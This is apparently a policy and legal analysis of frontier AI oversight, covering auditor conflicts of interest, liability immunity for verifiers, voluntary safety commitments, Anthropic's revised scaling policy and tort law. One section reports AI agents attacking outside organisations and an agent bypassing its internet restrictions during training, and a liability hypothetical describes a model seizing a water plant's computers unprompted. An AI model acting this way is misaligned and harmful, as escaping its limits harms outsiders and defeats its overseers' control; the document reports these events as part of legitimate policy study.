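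In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested a remedy on a randomly selected group of factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show which mattered most.

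California and the FRONTIER Act both let the developer choose its auditor. SB 813 lets an independent verification organization (IVO) charge the company it assesses market rates, but not a fee that depends on the result. Such a ban stops a developer from paying a bonus for a favorable report, but the developer can still put pressure on the IVO because it can hire a different one the next year. Very few companies would qualify as very large, so losing one client could ruin an IVO.

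King is more optimistic, arguing that competition will reward quality because no developer wants an auditor known for being slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. But a thorough auditor may well be slow and expensive, so developers would have good reason to prefer one that was quick, cheap and easily satisfied. The main safeguard would be an official's willingness to revoke that auditor's licence.

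Auditors may also hope to work for their clients. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted law forbids an individual to seek or accept such a job only during the audit.

The FRONTIER Act includes a check similar to Gujarat's repeat measurements. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. A second expert's assessment of AI safeguards would settle a dispute less easily than a second smoke reading does, but an IVO that expected one would still have to be more careful. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs and how independent they were. Having Commerce assign the IVOs and pay them from fees on developers would address the conflict of interest more directly.

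### Who answers for a wrong approval

The FRONTIER Act would make a licensed IVO immune, under both federal and state law, from claims over any catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. If the IVO judged a developer's precautions adequate and the model later helped someone release a pathogen that killed 200 people, the victims' families could not sue the IVO for carelessness.

The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the families would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects vaccine makers in public health emergencies, and it covers someone who intentionally pursues a wrongful purpose, knows there is no justification and disregards an obvious and very serious risk. The families could not obtain the IVO's internal documents until the court had dealt with any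 early motion to dismiss. A business that lost $2 billion but suffered no injuries could not sue, even if the IVO had lied.

Few firms would take the job if one mistake could cost them billions, and an IVO could rarely pay such a sum anyway. But the immunity is much broader than this problem requires. Congress could have capped damages or required IVOs to carry insurance, and either would have left them a financial reason to be careful. Fathom's chief executive describes IVOs as "accountable for real-world outcomes", but under this bill that accountability would come almost entirely from the licence. Section 5 sets fines for developers but none for IVOs.

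California's enacted laws give auditors no comparable shield, so ordinary injury law applies, which is unsettled. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the state's Supreme Court held that investors who relied on a careless financial audit generally could not sue the auditor for negligence. But in *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in new shoes she had bought partly because they had the magazine's seal of approval. Someone who died from a pathogen would probably never have heard of the audit, which would make a similar claim harder.

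The developer remains the obvious defendant in either case. A favourable assessment does not give it immunity under the FRONTIER Act, but the developer could show the assessment to a jury as evidence that it had taken reasonable care.

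## Company promises in place of binding rules

On September 29, 2026, leaders of six technology companies promised at the White House to work with an outside auditor. Illinois is the only state that will require frontier developers to hire one, and its requirement does not start until 2028. A promise that no law requires a company to make is called a voluntary commitment. The state frontier laws grew partly out of earlier voluntary commitments, and at the federal level such commitments have largely taken the place of rules.

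### From the 2023 pledges to the Accord

In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Inflection made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Among other things, they agreed to have testers try to misuse their models, to share information about dangers with governments and one another, to protect unreleased model weights and to report publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies joined that September. Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

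The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues. The promises outlasted Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked. But *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody had set up a way to monitor them.

The promises made around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further. Twenty companies agreed to publish a safety framework and to define in it the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risk below that level. By late 2025, eight of the twenty had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

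The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is a single page. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four promises at length. Each company will have:

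- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks these controls and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of its board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they identify.

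None of these is a promise to hold back a dangerous model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also creates no government-appointed auditor and no common method, so each company chooses its own auditor and tests. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law as the technology develops.

Day-to-day oversight therefore falls to the companies' own boards. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the Accord, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by four officials, but it can't compel signatories to act. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised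 the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Outsiders cannot easily tell what the companies have done under the Accord since September. The four promises have no deadlines and do not require anyone to publish an auditor's findings, so a signatory could have finished all four steps or started none. Some of the steps also predated the Accord. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), many developers had internal safety teams before they signed. Anthropic had also already promised a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures.

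### What gives a promise force

A company's promise to the public is not normally a contract, and people usually can't sue if the company breaks it. But the promise can still gain force through the company's reputation, contracts with customers, laws against deception, and statutes that require the company to follow what it has published.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that developers often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. A public promise can also put pressure on competitors. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months.

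Some companies seem to feel this pressure much less. In July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, gave xAI an F in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team. Musk was still welcome at the White House in September to sign a safety promise.

A customer can give a developer's promise legal force by requiring it in a contract as a condition of buying. A bank, for example, could require a developer to tell it about stolen model weights within a day, and could sue or end the contract if the developer failed to do so. The contract protects the bank, but a third party harmed by the stolen model would normally have no right to enforce it.

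The federal government could use its own purchases in the same way. If a developer knowingly lied about required safeguards to get paid under a federal contract, the False Claims Act would let the government recover three times its losses, and an employee who knew about the lie could bring the case on the government's behalf. This works only if the government wants the safeguards. In its best-known dispute with a developer, the Pentagon instead demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic gave up the contract over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to the Future of Life Institute.

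Laws against deception apply even without a contract. The FTC has used its ban on deceptive practices against many companies that broke their privacy promises. Facebook settled one such case in 2012 without paying a fine, but accepted an order governing its future conduct. In 2019 it paid $5 billion after the commission accused it of violating that order. A developer that ignored a published safety promise could likewise face an order first and a fine only if it violated the order. State attorneys general enforce similar laws, and many can seek penalties for a first violation.

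How enforceable a promise is depends on its wording. If a company promises not to release a model that fails a particular test, its own test results can show that it broke the promise. A promise to "strive for" safety contains almost nothing that a court could measure. And because the law punishes dishonesty, a company that openly announced it was taking enormous risks would not be liable for deception.

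California's SB 53 comes closest to making company promises binding, because it penalises a large developer for breaking its own published framework. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The company can also rewrite the framework.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to withhold any model that gives novices real help making a pathogen, and on May 1 its tests show that a new model does. On May 2 the company amends the framework to allow the release if a competitor already offers a comparable model, and on May 3 it releases the model. SB 53 gives the company 30 days to publish the change and a justification, so it could wait until the end of the month to post both. Until then its website would still show the old promise, and the attorney general might argue that this misled the public. A careful company would avoid even that risk by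 publishing the amended framework before the release.

The duty to explain still has some value because executives may not want to defend such a change in public. But it doesn't make the change illegal, and Anthropic has shown that a company can withstand the embarrassment.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally used if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help make a biological weapon, the company would need stricter safeguards. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its precautions kept the risk acceptable. If it couldn't put those precautions in place in time, it would have to pause.

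Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, removed that language. Among several reasons, Anthropic (2026) said that the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial did not settle the question, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

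Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, no single company could provide some of the safeguards it would eventually need. The research organisation RAND had judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

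Another, less obvious argument for the change is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund list this among the company's justifications. The same problem affects any rule that relies on a company to report a fact that will cost it money.

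The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards in the first group, but moved protection against theft by state-backed hackers into the second. It also introduced two kinds of document:

- a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments;
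- Risk Reports every three to six months, which assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it decided to proceed.

An outside expert must review a Risk Report only when a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has redacted a significant part of the report.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, replied that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post recalled that Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment and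 urged him to hold the company to it.

The written record mostly supports Karnofsky. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to cover any competitor about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. So the pledge had been conditional for some time before Anthropic dropped it, but the condition was in a footnote, and the company did little to correct people who thought the pledge was firm.

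Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to accept it, because they thought an honest weaker promise was better than a strong one the company would not keep. They also made probably the best criticism of Anthropic's reasoning. If being careful alone puts a company at too great a disadvantage, the solution is a rule that binds every company, and Anthropic should have pushed much harder for one. Anthropic has since moved in that direction by accepting that a statute could let the government block unsafe releases.

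SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made the change, but it did little to protect the pledge. Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, and that document apparently did not include its most ambitious promise. Other companies can also put modest commitments in a framework that the state can enforce and bolder ones in a policy that it may not be able to enforce.

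OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, according to the Future of Life Institute. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting alternative. All four had promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risk they could not keep below an intolerable level. It is difficult to prove that any of them has broken that promise, because each decides what "intolerable" means.

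### Whether companies keep their promises

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence from each of the 16 signatories up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the full team settled the disagreements.

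The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Anthropic second with 80. Apple came last with 13, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did best where keeping the promise took little effort or helped sales. All 16 reported what their models could do, which they would have advertised anyway. But 11 scored zero on protecting model weights, and only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

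A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company may have done the work without disclosing it. That is quite likely for security, where publishing too much detail would help thieves. Other scores are too generous. Companies that didn't make AI-generated images or audio still received full marks for labelling them.

Stelling and colleagues measured how much the companies had promised by scoring twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A framework that combined the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could have promised much more by copying commitments from each other.

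Every framework scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk the company would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause. A company can hardly break a promise like that, so a high rate of compliance wouldn't be very reassuring. The study is limited because its benchmark comes from industries with decades of experience, it scores companies' written policies rather than their conduct, and it predates Anthropic's new policy.

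The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence available by June 3, 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The experts graded against an absolute standard, so a company could have kept all its promises and still received a poor grade. They also chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute acknowledges that it had to assume the companies' official reports were truthful.

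A more basic problem with all three studies is that they can't show how the companies would have behaved if they had promised nothing. The chemical industry offers a better comparison because only some firms joined its voluntary programme. The industry's main American trade association launched the programme, Responsible Care, in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Members had to adopt codes of practice on pollution and safety, but the association did not effectively punish those that fell short.

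*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared toxic emissions from plants inside and outside the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Members' plants improved no faster than non-members' and, if anything, more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. The study covered routine emissions in the programme's early years, so it doesn't show whether the programme prevented accidents. The industry association later began to require outside certification.

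Voluntary promises might work better in frontier AI than in chemicals, because only a few companies build the leading models and they watch one another closely, so a company that falls short is easier to notice. But King and Lenox could do their study only because federal law required plants to report their toxic releases every year, whether or not they had joined the programme. Frontier developers have no comparable federal duty, so a researcher repeating the study for AI would have to rely largely on what the companies chose to disclose.

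### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended some of their work in 2026 without a government order. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused for two weeks part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, the company halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these steps.

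OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

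These pauses are good evidence for the voluntary approach. No frontier law would have let a state official stop the training, and a federal official would have had to try stretching a power meant for something else. The companies knew which parts of their work were dangerous. Anthropic could suspend particular training environments and continue with the rest, while the Commerce Department's order in June had made two whole models unavailable to everyone. A legislature would have struggled to write a rule that precise, and the rule might have been out of date within months. OpenAI's decision to shelve a finished model suggests that a company will sometimes give up revenue for safety.

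But both companies acted only after their models had attacked outsiders, and they decided for themselves what to stop and when the danger had passed. OpenAI seems to have judged this poorly, since another agent escaped its restrictions just over three weeks after the company restarted its largest run on August 28. Nobody outside OpenAI had to agree that the new safeguards were adequate before the work resumed.

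The pauses are also hard to credit to the companies' promises, since both companies had weakened their pledges to pause before they paused. The incidents and the public attention that followed are a more likely explanation. If so, the public can expect a pause after an alarming and visible failure, but has less reason to expect one when a company finds something worrying in a private test and its competitors are about to release new models.

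The public also hears mainly about the pauses that happen, because a company that considered pausing and decided against it has no reason to announce that. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats have signalled that their oversight next year will cover how AI companies disclose safety incidents, so Congress may soon learn more.

Competition limits how long any one company will wait. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But none of the companies offered to go first, and the Future of Life Institute points out that these proposals depend on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms everyone can verify.

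AI companies that agree among themselves to slow down could face legal trouble, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, even if the motive is safety. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to "pace" development, and the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that the regular meetings promised in the Accord may raise similar concerns. Congress could remove this obstacle by requiring all frontier developers to stop under the same conditions, or by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law.

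## What liability law already makes developers answer for

Injury law applies to AI developers even in states with no AI statute, and they cannot opt out of it the way they can rewrite their safety promises. As Lawfare explains, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who have never bought anything from it.

Negligence is the only kind of injury claim that clearly covers AI developers under existing law, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Product liability may cover them too, and public officials can sometimes sue over public nuisance or unfair competition.

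### A negligence claim against a developer

To win, an injured person must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

Suppose 60 people in a small town fall ill after the water plant's control system is hacked. In the first version, an extortionist hacked it using code that a frontier model wrote for him. In the second, an office manager asked the model to find cheap computing power, and the model took over the plant's computers without being told to.

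Duty is easier to establish in the second version, because the developer's own system did the damage and the residents suffered physical harm. In the first, the developer would argue that it has no duty to protect strangers from its customers' crimes. Courts sometimes accept such arguments on policy grounds and dismiss a case before a jury hears it. Car dealers, for instance, need not check that buyers have a driving licence. Ramakrishnan finds it implausible that a developer should be liable merely because its model taught someone to code well enough to become a hacker. But he calls it indefensible to conclude, as some in the industry do, that developers are never liable for misuse. A court would probably ask how specific the model's help was and how easily the developer could have blocked it.

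OpenAI is disputing how far this duty extends in lawsuits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In October 2026 it asked a federal court to dismiss three of them, arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also argued, in a suit over the same shooting, that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Even if OpenAI wins on the factual-information argument, the ruling might not help a developer whose model wrote custom attack code.

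Breach means failing to take reasonable care. The judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in 1947. Put in terms of a single precaution, a company is careless if it skips one for which

C < r × L

where C is the cost of the precaution, r is how much it lowers the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Ramakrishnan gives figures that fit this formula. A developer can spend $10 million on safety and leave a 1 percent risk of a $200 billion catastrophe, or spend $50 million and leave a 0.5 percent risk. The better programme costs $40 million more but prevents $1 billion of expected loss, so choosing the cheaper one is negligent. Real juries get no such numbers. They usually hear an instruction to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done.

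For the extortionist's attack, they would look at whether the developer monitored accounts and fixed known ways around its safeguards. The second version is harder. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law fails when a model does something that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because then "there is simply no reasonable precaution" that the developer neglected. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take. Calling a model's behaviour unpredictable would be an awkward defence to put to a jury, and Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had used it in court.

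Ramakrishnan's answer works best when the remaining danger was large and the developer knew about it. If the developer had good reason to think the danger was small, a conscientious jury should find that it took reasonable care, and the residents would get no compensation.

Plaintiffs would also struggle to find out what happened inside the company. Courts have long let juries infer carelessness from certain accidents, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window, without evidence of who did what. Ramakrishnan wants courts to treat clear malfunctions by AI models the same way, so that a model's unprompted break-in would be enough to get a case to a jury.

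To prove causation, the residents must show that the model contributed to the attack and that it would not have done so if the developer had been careful. A developer that skipped a safety test could argue that the test would have found nothing. Weil considers this a serious obstacle, since nobody can reliably trace a model's decisions through its inner workings. But courts have relaxed the requirement when it would defeat a whole class of good claims. For example, if a manufacturer gave no warning, many courts presume that the customer would have heeded one.

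The developer could also argue that the extortionist would have managed with another model, or that his crime was the real cause of the harm. The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because a crime doesn't normally excuse a careless defendant if the possibility of that crime is what made the conduct risky. Proving that the extortionist used this model at all could be harder. A company that runs its own model usually keeps logs, but if he had downloaded the weights, there might be no record. As Ramakrishnan points out, the causation rule therefore gives developers a perverse reason to release the weights, which is the riskier choice.

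Finally, the law has to recognise the loss. Illness and damaged equipment qualify, but a brewery that closed for a week because it had no clean water would usually recover nothing, since negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses. For the same reason, if a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against the developer. She can't sue the agent either, because it isn't a legal person. Ramakrishnan would extend the developer's duty to cover conduct by an AI agent that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it.

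A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The injured person must still prove their case.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

A company that sells a defective product can be liable without proof that it was careless. The defect may lie in how the company made one item, in the design of the whole line, or in the warnings. To judge a design, courts ask whether the product was as safe as consumers would expect, or whether a safer, practical alternative existed. The second test is close to negligence, but courts applying it focus on the product instead of the company's conduct.

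All this applies only to products. Courts generally judge harm from intangible services under negligence, as Fathom notes, and software has features of both.

The best-known ruling came in May 2025 from a Florida federal court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* explains that the judge treated the app as a product for claims about design features, such as the lack of an age check, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Lawyers disagree about what the court decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The judge was ruling on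 a motion to dismiss, which tests whether a complaint would succeed if its allegations were true. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial followed.

The next important ruling may come from San Francisco, where a state court is handling twelve suits against OpenAI together. Of the eight described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five concern deaths. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings. In April a federal judge let a related suit over a murder-suicide continue alongside the state case, but he decided only whether the two suits overlapped too much, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Tech Justice Law announced three more suits on October 16.

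Social media cases offer some guidance on AI liability. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube for harming a young user, because the jury had evidence that design features injured her regardless of the content she saw. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the companies had relied on the First Amendment and on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Meta expects to win on appeal. Design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot, because the harmful feature is often the text itself. But the developer's own model writes that text, so Section 230 should protect the developer less.

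Whether an AI model counts as a product matters less for catastrophic risk than one might expect from the number of lawsuits about it. Product liability covers things a company sells or distributes commercially. It would probably not apply if a model escaped during training, if hackers stole its weights, or, in many cases, if the developer gave the weights away. Victims would then need to prove negligence.

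### A safety framework as evidence

A developer's published framework can help either side in a lawsuit. The developer can use it to show that it considered the danger and followed a sensible process. In the suit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, both sides point to the same safety tests. OpenAI cited them in its defense, along with a published safety scorecard. The family's complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch before a competitor.

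Matching the rest of the industry is useful evidence of care, but a court can still hold a company liable. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 case in which an owner's tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried radios, but the court, in an opinion by Learned Hand, still held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. A frontier developer could lose in the same way. A lawyer for the victims could collect the best commitments from competitors' frameworks and ask why this company had made so few of them. Most frameworks would compare badly, judging by the scores that Stelling and colleagues gave them.

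A developer is in a worse position if it breaks its own framework. Courts generally let juries hear that a company violated an internal rule, but they don't treat the violation as automatic proof of carelessness, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does. Violating a statute is more serious. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, the violation can establish that the company breached its duty of care if the statute was meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of injury they suffered. Plaintiffs in four of the eight ChatGPT suits use this doctrine, all relying on California's ban on assisting suicide.

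Under SB 53, a large developer violates state law if it fails to follow its own framework, so victims of a catastrophe could try the same argument. The developer would respond that the legislature authorized only the attorney general to enforce the law. No court appears to have ruled on this.

In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026) advises companies to be cautious in how they talk about their commitment to best practices. Fear of liability can also discourage testing, because a worrying result shows that the company knew of the danger, and if the company goes ahead anyway, a jury may add punitive damages. Ramakrishnan regards this as the main weakness of relying on lawsuits, because the public depends on developers to discover these risks. He concludes that regulators or independent experts need to make sure that companies investigate.

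### When a federal standard blocks a claim

Someone with a good claim under state law can still lose it because of a federal safety standard. Two Supreme Court cases show when.

Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda that had seat belts but no airbag, and she sued Honda for leaving it out. Federal rules required carmakers to put automatic protection in only some of that year's cars and let them choose between airbags and alternatives such as automatic belts. Regulators wanted a mix of devices so that they could compare them and the public could get used to them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that federal law barred her suit because a state-law duty to install airbags would have defeated that plan.

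Congress had included a savings clause, a provision that preserves state claims. Under it, meeting a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". The court held that this clause protected injury suits from the statute's own preemption clause but not from conflict preemption. Geier lost even though Congress had apparently tried to preserve such suits.

Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug's label, which warned of the danger but didn't rule out the method. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court voted six to three to let her keep her award against the manufacturer. It held that the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the agency's permission, and that Congress had not intended federal approval to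 replace injury suits, so the approved label was only a minimum.

Suppose a federal agency let developers choose among three safeguards meant to stop AI models from helping with biological weapons, and the victims of an attack argued that the developer should have used all three. If the agency had offered the choice because it wanted to learn which safeguard worked best, the developer could rely on *Geier*. If the agency had only set a minimum, *Wyeth* would favour the victims. Much would depend on the reasons officials had recorded for the rule years earlier.

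No developer can make the *Geier* argument today, because there is no binding federal safety standard for frontier models. A federal decision not to regulate doesn't normally block state lawsuits either. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Coast Guard had considered requiring propeller guards on boats and decided against it, but the Supreme Court still let a man sue over a missing guard after a propeller killed his wife.

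If Congress sets a standard, a general savings clause like the one in *Geier* may not be enough to preserve state injury claims. A safer clause would state that the federal rules are minimums and that holding a developer liable for failing to take further precautions does not conflict with them. Without a savings clause, a law that displaced state "requirements" could end most injury claims about the same risks, leaving victims without a replacement remedy unless Congress created one.

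### Strict liability for catastrophic harm

Weil wants developers to pay for certain harms even if they were careful. The law already treats some abnormally dangerous activities this way. In the standard example, a company whose blasting breaks windows must pay for them, and the owners don't have to prove that it was careless. Under such a rule, frontier developers would have to weigh the risk that remains after they take precautions when deciding whether to build or release a model.

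Courts are unlikely to extend strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to AI developers on their own. They have usually applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, and a leading summary of American injury law excludes activities in common use. As more companies develop models with dangerous capabilities, it will become harder to argue that developing them is abnormal.

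Ramakrishnan also opposes the idea on policy grounds. A developer receives only part of the benefit its model creates, so making it pay for all the harm could lead it to withhold useful abilities. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and the people fixing the flaws. Weil answers that governments should subsidise the benefits directly. But a general subsidy would not stop a developer from blocking a particular use that might get it sued, and a subsidy for each useful ability would be very hard to administer.

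The benefits argument is much less convincing when a model acts without instruction. Nobody loses anything valuable if developers are too cautious about models breaking into water plants. Ramakrishnan partly accepts this, since he would let juries infer carelessness from such behaviour and is open to making the developer prove that it was careful. If the developer had to prove this, he and Weil would differ in practice only over developers that could.

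His other objection concerns companies too small to pay for the catastrophe. A developer with $5 billion in assets, choosing between the same two safety programmes, can lose no more than that $5 billion. Under strict liability, halving a 1 percent risk saves the company only $25 million on average, so it won't spend the extra $40 million. Under negligence, the better programme could free it from liability altogether, which is worth $50 million. This assumes that courts can recognise the right level of care, which is doubtful for a new technology. Weil's own remedy is to award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that a developer pays while it can still afford to.

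In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) reject a single liability rule for AI. They would apply negligence, product liability or strict liability depending on how the AI is used and what kind of harm it causes.

Few bills go as far as Weil, but Rhode Island's S 358, which state senator Victoria Gu introduced in 2025, came close. It would have made developers of large models liable, even if they had been careful, when a model injured someone other than its user through conduct that would be wrongful in a human. In Congress, Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let injured people sue in federal court and classify AI systems as products nationwide, which would settle the dispute in the ChatGPT cases for future claims. Michigan and Florida legislators have proposed narrower rights to sue over chatbots that harm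 children.

### Shields for developers that meet a standard

Other bills would reduce liability through safe harbours, which protect a company from some or all claims if it meets specified conditions. Supporters argue that safe harbours give companies a reason to adopt good practices and let them predict what they might owe.

In 2026, Illinois considered a very broad liability shield, SB 3444. It would have protected a frontier developer from liability for disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, as long as the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A careless developer that published the reports would have owed victims nothing, even if the precautions in them were poor. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which does not change injury law.

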